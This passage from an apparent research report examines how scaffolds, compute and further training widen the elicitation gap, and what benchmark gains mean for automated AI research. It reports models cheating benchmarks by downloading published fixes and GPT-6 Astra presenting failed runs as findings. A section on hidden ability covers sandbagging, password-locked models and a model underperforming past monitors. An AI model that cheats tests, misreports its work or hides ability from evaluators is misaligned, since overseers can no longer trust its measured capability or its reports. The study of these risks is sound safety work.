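Each score has an error of two to three points, so most of these gaps could be partly noise. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a similar difference on SWE-bench Verified, where developers' own results were about two to four points above the best results from open scaffolds. Changing the model raised scores far more. In one minimal scaffold, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised the score by 24 points.

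Most such comparisons run each pairing of model and scaffold once, although the same agent's results vary from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same test. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and reran every model in at least one of those scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed with a new scaffold, and the median was the same for a rerun. The tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run were not the ones that it alone solved in the next run.

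No scaffold was consistently best. On the easier tasks, where there were enough tasks to measure small differences, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. But the choice of scaffold mattered for a few models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode was eight to nine points behind, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An assessor usually has to judge one model, and an average over models would hide both effects.

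Liu and Han's result also changes how to read *ReCreate* (2026), which reports that five scaffolds with the same model solved a total of 184 coding problems, while the best single scaffold solved 147. *ReCreate* treats the other 37 as problems a better scaffold could solve. Some of them may have been solved by luck, because five runs in one scaffold would also solve more problems in total than a single run.

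*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result on work closer to research engineering. Agents attempted 65 tasks that involved making software run faster. The best of three models beat the worst by 12.7 points on average, but no difference between the three scaffolds was statistically significant, and OpenCode and Claude Code were 0.1 points apart. The scaffolds may still differ, but by too little for 65 tasks to reveal.

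These studies compared finished, widely used scaffolds. They show that an assessor who already uses a good one probably won't gain much by switching to another. They didn't measure how much a team could gain by building a scaffold for a particular job, as METR did for kernels.

### Whether the gains are shrinking

If developers now train good working habits into their models, scaffolds should have less to add. Several results fit this. IterativeAgent helped o1 mainly by keeping it from stopping early, which wouldn't help a model that already keeps working. Epoch AI found larger scaffold effects on weaker models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for other models. Better receiving models benefited less, because they made fewer mistakes to correct and the scaffold was more likely to disrupt what they already did well.

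*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of models on one coding test, SWE-bench Verified. AI agents rewrote the scaffolds, which raised the score of a small Qwen model from 2025 by 27 points and that of a newer, larger one by 8. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gain, although that run used a different rewriting method.

Part of this pattern may come from the tests, because a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to improve. On Dan, Da and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in Claude Code, so a better scaffold could add at most 0.6 points. The share of failures that a scaffold removes is a fairer measure. By that measure, GPT-5.5's five-point gain on Terminal-Bench, which removed 24% of its failures, was larger than GPT-4o's ten-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, which removed 13%, though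 the two tests are different.

There is also direct evidence that strong models can still gain from scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require tools and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from structured scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did. This contradicted the prediction Starace had published before running the experiment, that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The advantage of the multi-agent scaffold over ReAct did not extend to the Google and OpenAI models, so model family seemed to matter more than ability. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol still benefited from procedures written by developers, even though it had all the information and tools it needed to devise them itself.

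Training models as agents may also increase the number of points they lose in the wrong scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the scores of untuned models varied much less. This would help explain why Opus 4.5 did so badly in CORE-Agent. A new scaffold may then raise scores a great deal if the assessor has not yet found one that suits the model, but only a little otherwise.

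### Extra compute

A new scaffold often uses more compute than the old one, and a plain scaffold with the same budget might do just as well. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of its attempts on MLE-bench. When Chan and colleagues gave it six attempts at each competition and counted the best, the figure was 17.0%, almost exactly what the stronger o1-preview achieved in one attempt. If every attempt at every competition had had the same independent 8.7% chance, six would have produced a medal in 42% of competitions:

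1 − (1 − 0.087)⁶ ≈ 0.42

The actual gain was much smaller because the successes were concentrated in competitions that suited the model. Repeated attempts help only on tasks a model sometimes solves. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its score only to 11.8%, and it didn't use a second graphics processor when given one.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared repeated attempts with scaffold improvement on Terminal-Bench, using three models and a budget of five rounds. When the model made five attempts and chose the one it thought best, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. When an agent used the rounds to improve the scaffold instead, the score was 67.4%, slightly below the starting score. When the tests that decide whether a solution is correct were available, five attempts with the unchanged scaffold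 reached 82.0%, and a single attempt with the improved scaffold reached 69.7%.

Extra compute can't explain every gain, since Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code at half the cost. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how a scaffold managed a model's limited memory, by shortening old tool results and stepping in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model then solved 72 of 169 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 43. It had only about 20,000 tokens of memory at a time, so an agent with far more memory would probably gain less.

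Gains from extra compute still count towards a safety margin, but an assessor can measure them on the day of the test by raising the budget. The price of running a scaffold also matters. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that scaffolds with pass rates at most eight points apart differed by a factor of up to 40 in tokens used per solved task.

### Scaffolds tuned to the test

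Some scaffolds now improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps an archive of all the agents it has produced and builds new ones from them, so several lines of development can continue at once. A change that seems useless at first can therefore lead to a better agent later. Newer systems use a similar loop in which an agent reads the records of failed tasks, edits the scaffold, reruns the tasks and keeps the highest-scoring version.

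This loop can find tricks that work only on the test. The method of Ding and colleagues splits a gain into three parts. First they give the old scaffold as much compute as the new one uses, and count any improvement as the effect of compute. Then they look for shortcuts in the new scaffold, such as stored answers, switch them off and count the drop as overfitting. Whatever remains is the most that could be a real improvement:

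total gain = overfitting + compute + remainder

This method divides the small Qwen model's 27-point gain on SWE-bench Verified into about 6 points from overfitting, 6 from compute and a remainder of 15. Across the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and compute 14%. In the most extreme case, on a test of household tasks, the finished scaffold scored 100% without calling the language model. It had become an ordinary program with a list of where 47 kinds of object usually are.

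Overfitting was less of a problem on SWE-bench Verified than on the other tests, and was small in most cases. But for two of the Qwen models, the analysis assigned the whole gain to the remainder, yet the new scaffold did worse than the old one on unseen tasks. So even the remainder can overstate the improvement. Wang and colleagues also found that improved scaffolds carried over poorly to new tasks, and in *TransHarness* (2026) some gains became losses on a different benchmark.

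Wang and colleagues did find one kind of task where rewriting the scaffold clearly helped. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, it beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% for the same budget. They think the games suit this method because models have plenty of room to improve, the rules are new to them and the score gives detailed feedback. Some research engineering, such as speeding up an unusual training program, has the same features. An assessor should therefore be cautious about concluding from small gains on familiar bug fixes that new scaffolds would not help with such work.

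A scaffold can also raise a score by giving the model access to the answers. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, 71% of the runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve, and only 237 of those successes remained after they blocked the site. A comparison between a scaffold with a browser and one without may therefore measure cheating. SWE-bench Verified is also increasingly contaminated, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), so a scaffold might gain points by helping a model recall a fix it saw in training.

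### Published successes

Published gains are biased upward because researchers have little reason to write about scaffolds that don't help. Even without that bias, choosing the best of several scaffolds inflates its score. Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If a team tried ten equally good scaffolds and reported only the highest score, that score would on average be about 2.3 points too high. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that rewrites scaffolds automatically. It reports 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, against 74.7% with a hand-engineered scaffold. The system searched for its scaffold on the same tasks used for the final score, so the 1.7-point advantage is weak evidence of any improvement.

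Comparisons are more trustworthy when the people running them have no scaffold of their own to promote. Those by Liu and Han and by Vats and Golev found mostly small differences. The CORE-Bench result is also credible because the team reported that its own scaffold had lost.

Secrecy, by contrast, biases the published gains downward. METR did not release KernelAgent's code, because it did not want to help speed up AI development. AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their best internal scaffolds private. So although the published gains may be too high for a typical outsider, they may be too low for a developer's research staff.

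### Gains long after release

All the machine-learning comparisons in the table took place within nine months of the model's release, and Terminal-Bench ran both scaffolds for each model within a day of each other. Most of these results therefore measure how far one scaffold fell short of another that was available at the time. Claude Code, for example, already existed when the Princeton team first tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. An assessor could have found the gain from switching to Claude Code immediately, so it is poor evidence of how much scaffolds invented a year later will raise scores.

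Liu and Han cite a study that ran a single model in 35 consecutive releases of the same coding scaffold. It found no significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled. One scaffold with one model can't establish a general rule, but the result is evidence against the idea that ordinary product development steadily improves an old model's performance.

Newer models are a more plausible source of late gains. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini to use on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The small model scored about 0.49 on its own, 0.76 on average with these scaffolds and 0.91 with the best of them, close to the 0.94 it reached with a scaffold based on human ideas. Once a stronger model had written a scaffold, the small model could use it without further help. Such efforts have been less successful on coding. *TransHarness* cites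 a result from *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve scaffolds, in which a simple scaffold still trailed OpenCode after a model had improved it.

An assessor can check for this kind of gain without forecasting it. Each time a stronger model comes out, the assessor can have it write a scaffold for the older model, using practice tasks, then retest the older model on tasks neither model has seen.

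## What further training adds, and who can do it

Further training changes a model's weights, while a scaffold changes what the model reads and what happens to its output. The effect of training can therefore carry over to other scaffolds, and training usually adds nothing to the cost of running the model. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, training accounted for most of the total gain. Only people who have the weights, or whose provider sells a training service, can train the model further.

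### Two ways to change the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of good work, such as records of an agent fixing bugs, and adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce similar text. The examples can come from people, from a stronger model or from the model's own successes. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent whose training took 40 days on one graphics processor, or the equivalent on several, and cost about $2,000. With the same method, an open model specialised to one codebase matched or outperformed the model that had generated its training examples. A developer could specialise a model to its own research code in this way.

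Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts. A common method, GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, for example 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the actions in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

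In the standard version, the adjustment for attempt *i* is proportional to

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes solves, as well as an automatic checker and enough computers to run thousands of attempts.

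### Coding agents trained by outsiders

The coding agent DeepSWE shows how much outsiders could improve a model in 2025 with reinforcement learning alone. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that the company and its partner Agentica trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on about 4,500 coding tasks, excluding any from the projects used in the final test, SWE-bench Verified. After 200 rounds, the model's score on that test had risen from 23% to 42%.

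The run took six days on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. *PostTrainBench* puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the run would have cost roughly $23,000 to $28,000, excluding staff and failed experiments. Together AI then raised the score to 59% by having the trained model make 16 attempts at each task and using other models and generated tests to pick one. Scaffolding can therefore add to the gains from training, and a margin based on only one of them may be too small.

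Newer models score much higher before further training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 57.2% of 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks. That is well above DeepSWE's 42% for a single attempt, although Qwen3.5-9B is much smaller. Reinforcement learning on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym raised its score to 60.2%, or to 62.6% when they first removed or repaired tasks with faulty tests. On SWE-bench Pro, training on the original tasks brought no gain, while training on the corrected set added 2.4 points.

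These small gains fit the view that further training adds little once a developer has trained a model well. But the model made only about 10,000 attempts during training, while DeepSWE's made about 100,000. Faulty tasks also limited what it could learn. Of the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. One test required a warning message whose exact wording the task description never gave. Among the original training tasks that the model had never solved, 74% had such a fault.

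This may help explain why Together AI saw little improvement when it tried SWE-Gym, where its model often failed every attempt at a task. An assessor who fine-tunes a model before release and sees no gain may have reached the model's limit, or may have used poor training tasks. If the tasks were poor, someone with better ones could do much better with the same method.

The best-funded example is Composer 2, from the coding-tool company Cursor. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in a close copy of its own product. This second stage used graphics processors in three regions, so the project was much larger than DeepSWE.

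| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | none | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, the gain is 8.6 points when measured in Cursor's scaffold but only 0.7 points when compared with Moonshot's figure. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from teaching the model to use Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is more than 10 points by either comparison.

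The largest gain was on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short and vague, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests. Cursor had chosen training tasks to resemble this kind of work. An AI company that trained a model on its own research problems might likewise see a large gain on the work that matters for automated research and a small one on public tests.

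Cursor also found that its model's best result from several attempts improved along with the average during reinforcement learning. This is evidence against what some researchers think, which is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If they were right, an assessor could find a rough ceiling before release by giving the model many attempts at each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once. For Cursor's model, this method would have underestimated what it could do after training.

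### Machine-learning engineering

Reinforcement learning is slower for machine-learning tasks because checking an attempt often means training another model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 196 seconds per code run on tasks from MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions. If a model makes four attempts at a task and runs code 20 times in each, a single training task takes more than four hours, unless some of the work runs in parallel.

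The Meta researchers had AI agents write 848 imitation competitions with only 50 to 200 data samples each. Running the code then took about 14 seconds, which cuts the four hours to 19 minutes. The researchers also gave partial rewards for results such as a valid entry or a score above the median, because a model rewarded only for gold medals rarely earns any reward.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on these tasks and tested it on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions. Its medal rate doubled from 13.6% (three medals) to 27.3% (six). In the AIRA scaffold the rate rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, but in AIDE it stayed at 13.6%. So even a change to the weights may help in one scaffold and not in another.

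Supervised fine-tuning carried over less well. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to 60 competitions. This lowered the share of valid entries from 71% to 18% on a different set of competitions, run in a scaffold the model had not seen in training. An assessor who tested the model only in that setting would have concluded that training had made it worse.

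Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, achieved a larger gain on the same 22 competitions with a related Qwen model. Their method saves every program that the model writes, including the failures, as a possible starting point for another attempt. It then favours the starting points from which the model has most to learn, which it measures as

P = σ × (1 − μ)

where μ and σ are again the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, with a limit on σ. If the attempts from one starting point have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, P is 0.15. If the model has nearly mastered another, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, P is 0.005. If every attempt fails, P is zero.

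| Training method | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 34.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on records from the AceGRPO run | 36.4% |
| AceGRPO | 51.5% |

With the same number of reinforcement learning steps, AceGRPO produced about three times the gain of standard GRPO. An assessor who tried only standard GRPO before release would have missed most of the gain that AceGRPO later made possible. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because the trained model's results varied by about nine points between runs.

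The starting scores may also understate what the models could do before further training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which neither team trained, won medals in 31.8% of these competitions in the ReAct scaffold of Zhou and colleagues and in 60.6% in the tests of Cai and colleagues. A better scaffold might therefore have produced part of a training gain without the training. For example, AceGRPO cut the average number of steps the model needed to produce its first valid entry from 18.5 to 3.7. A scaffold that helped the untrained model past its early errors might have achieved some of that reduction.

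Training can also focus on a single problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) compared a trained 3-billion-parameter model with much larger models that were only prompted. The small model did best on 8 of 12 tasks, counting the best of 128 samples after training. Training for one task this way is expensive, but a developer might accept the cost for a problem as valuable as speeding up its main training program.

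### Second rounds on the same base

Developers can return to a base model months after its release. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the newer model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 but is trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 73.7%, according to handyai's newsletter *Model Drop*. On Terminal-Bench, the second round of training added about half as much as the first, despite using many more tasks.

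Some of what a model learns from further training may be shortcuts. While rebuilding a feature, Composer 2.5 once worked out the deleted code's interface from a leftover cache file. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such cases, and an assessor who retests a model after such training should look for them too.

Grok 4.6 is an example from a frontier developer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had released it only a month after Grok 4.5. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, SpaceXAI lists 56 for Grok 4.5 and 61 for Grok 4.6, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes three stages of training:

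- **Supplemental training:** a longer run than Grok 4.5 had received, with engineering data and text written by other models.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** on examples that Grok 4.5 had generated and other models had filtered.
- **Reinforcement learning:** on agent tasks that included making code for graphics processors faster, which is part of AI research.

Grok 4.6 probably has the same base model as Grok 4.5, since Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.6 doesn't mention a new one, whereas Cursor describes Grok 4.7 as having a "new, larger base model". But SpaceXAI seems to have repeated the later stages of training, so the five-point gain doesn't show how much anyone could have improved the finished Grok 4.5 by training it further.

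The margin for Grok 4.5 has to cover this gain if the developer's own researchers start using the new version before the developer tests it, because the old assessment is then the only one that applies. If the developer tests first, the new version gets its own assessment, and the old margin doesn't need to cover the gain.

### Models that hide their ability

The gains described so far rest on the assumption that a model tries its best in a test. A model that deliberately underperforms creates a different kind of elicitation gap, because it already has the ability but withholds it. Better tools may not help, since the model can underperform with them too.

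In 2024, researchers at Redwood Research and elsewhere tested whether further training could recover hidden abilities. They used password-locked models, which they had trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no examples. These models hid their ability because the researchers had trained them to, and they did not actively resist the new training.

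In later audits, the UK AI Security Institute also found training more dependable than prompting for recovering hidden ability. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for a safety margin, because the assessor needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score. A more serious limitation is that training requires correct examples or reliable grading, which are hard to get for open research questions.

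Monitoring a model's written reasoning may not catch deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence that it can do so, but not that it tends to. The result still weakens any assessment that relies on these monitors to rule out deliberate underperformance. A larger safety margin is a poor substitute for fine-tuning here, because a model could hide any amount of ability.

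### How access changes the margin

Customers of a closed model can train it only as far as the provider allows. METR, for example, could not use reinforcement learning in its work with GPT-4. The provider can also refuse dangerous training data or close the service. So for customers, the margin has to cover new scaffolds and perhaps a modest gain from supervised fine-tuning. In 2026, Anthropic limited the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier models. Such a limit can reduce what customers achieve in AI research without lowering the model's underlying ability.

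For automated research, an assessment of a closed model should be based on what the developer's own staff could do with the methods in this section, even if customers can't train the model. The developer can keep this margin small by testing each substantially retrained version before its researchers use it. Grok 4.6 came a month after its predecessor, so without this rule, tests every six months would be too infrequent.

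If the developer publishes the weights, the margin has to cover what the most capable group likely to train them could achieve. Almost anyone with a few thousand dollars could further train a small model. Expertise also matters less than it did, because AI agents can do some of the work. In one run described by *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small Gemma model for about nine hours and raised its score on short programming problems from zero to 37.3%, using $4.62 of paid model access and at most about $30 of chip time. The Gemma model had not been trained to follow instructions, so a finished model would gain much less.

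Further training of a trillion-parameter model takes much more equipment, and few groups could do what Cursor did, but one such group is enough to invalidate an assessment. Before publishing, a developer can itself train the model on research tasks, with the largest budget it expects outsiders to have, and replace part of the margin with the measured gain. A run the size of DeepSWE's would cost a frontier developer very little. The remaining margin has to cover better data and new methods, and AceGRPO suggests that the allowance for new methods may need to be larger than the gain from the standard method.

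A thief who copies a closed model's weights can train them further, possibly with the resources of a state or a rival AI company. The thief might have private methods outside Anthropic's earlier "widely accessible" standard. The thief may lack the developer's training tasks, internal tools and staff, but the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy if later methods take it past the threshold. Unless the assessor is confident that the weights are secure, the margin for a closed model should therefore be closer to the one for published weights, and based on the likely thief's training budget.

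## Whether higher benchmark scores mean more automated research

People use benchmarks to measure the gains from scaffolds and further training, but an automated-research threshold concerns what a model can do for an AI company's research. Assessors often rely on the same benchmarks to measure those gains and to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI lists four test sets under AI self-improvement: one based on the company's own pull requests (proposed changes to code), 30 competitions from MLE-bench, 10 papers from PaperBench, and a set of questions called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. If a new scaffold raised a model's score on such a test by ten points, the assessor would still have to work out how much closer the model had come to the threshold.

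### What ten points are worth

Suppose a research team hands some of its tasks to agents. These tasks used to take a share *p* of the team's time. The agents return usable work on a fraction *f* of them, and people redo the rest. Describing each task and checking the result takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would have needed to do it. The team's speed then increases by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − p(f − c))

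The table shows what happens when a better scaffold raises the agents' benchmark score from 60% to 70%.

| Assumptions | Speed at 60% | Speed at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can attempt all the work, and checking takes no time | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| They can attempt half of the work | 1.43× | 1.54× |
| As above, and checking takes a fifth of the human time | 1.25× | 1.33× |
| As above, and only half of the solutions that pass the test are usable | 1.05× | 1.08× |

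These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the team's speed depends on things a benchmark doesn't measure. Improving the scaffold enough to go from 80% to 90% would double the team's speed under the first set of assumptions, where the last few points matter most, but would hardly change it under the last set.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Even a hundredfold speedup in the work that agents can do brings only a small overall speedup if the remaining work stays slow. If agents can attempt half of the work, perfect agents would at most double the team's speed. AI progress might speed up by less than that, which is why Anthropic's acceleration criterion does not count doubling researchers' productivity as enough.

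### Code that passes the tests

The assumption that half of the passing solutions are unusable is close to what researchers found for SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. They asked four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into a project, to review 296 fixes written by five models. Most of the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's twelve projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

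Maintainers don't always agree on which fixes are good enough. When they reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. The researchers divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rate was still about 24 points below the benchmark score on average, and the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

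The study provides less evidence on whether a *gain* on the benchmark is real. Benchmark scores rose about 10 points a year faster than approval rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Benchmark progress may therefore have overstated progress in usable code, but the evidence for this is weak. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

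The reasons for rejection matter as much to an assessor as the rate. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a fix after a review. The researchers thought that better prompting could solve many of the problems. A scaffold that told the model to follow the project's conventions might make far more of its fixes acceptable, but the benchmark wouldn't measure this gain from elicitation because the tests don't check style. A scaffold that keeps rewriting code until it passes the tests might instead raise the score by ten points but add little that anyone would use.

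Automatic tests can also reject good work, as the tests for many SWE-Gym tasks did. OpenAI explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every correct solution. Further training could then raise a score by teaching the model to guess what the tests require.

Cheating is a more extreme version of the same problem. A scaffold that lets a model find the answers, as in the SWE-bench runs where models downloaded published fixes, may raise the score by many points but does not help the model do research.

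### Work graded by people

One way to avoid automatic grading is to give models real work and have people judge it. Epoch AI does this with tasks its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. It takes the requirements a human employee would have to meet and scores a model by the share of them its work meets. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task to the model.

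Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warned that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran one pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

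A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. An assessor who looked only at the index would have thought them about equally close to replacing Epoch AI's researchers.

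On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a further problem for scaffolds that rely on a model to pick its best answer.

An employee standard is demanding, and work that falls short of it can still save time. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. A model's score on a task can therefore rise for a long time before anyone can hand the task over, until a few more points are enough. A ten-point gain from a new scaffold might automate a whole task or nothing.

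Recent models have also improved quickly on tasks graded by people. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, at least as well as a professional did. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The rise to 15.8% came from newer models in stronger scaffolds, so it doesn't show how much the scaffolds contributed. Few of the projects resemble AI research.

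### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. The threshold is about this kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
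| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The best models now solve nearly all the tasks on some coding benchmarks, but those scores have evidently not carried over to this kind of engineering at OpenAI, perhaps because the code is part of a large private system with many requirements that aren't written into any test.

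This spread makes the averages hard to interpret. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task and switched 19 of every 100 tasks from serving code to monitoring, the average success rate would rise by ten points even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. They probably choose more suitable tasks as they learn what agents are good at, so part of the increase since March may reflect the researchers' experience.

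The figures also can't separate the effect of elicitation from that of better models. OpenAI's models, their scaffolds and the amount of computing power all changed over these months. The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. To measure elicitation's share, OpenAI would have to run the March model in the October scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same budget.

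Human help also makes a large difference. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this is a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Without help, the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. Better tools for directing agents might therefore help them reach a threshold based on faster research sooner, but not one based on replacing researchers.

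The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". In interviews, they said people had come up with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may now contribute to more than the engineering.

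Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It estimated this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a human and depends partly on Claude's own ratings. Those ratings need an independent check because models have preferred their own work to better human work in Epoch AI's tests.

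There is better evidence that agents are speeding up research, but it still depends on benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, staff surveys and interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

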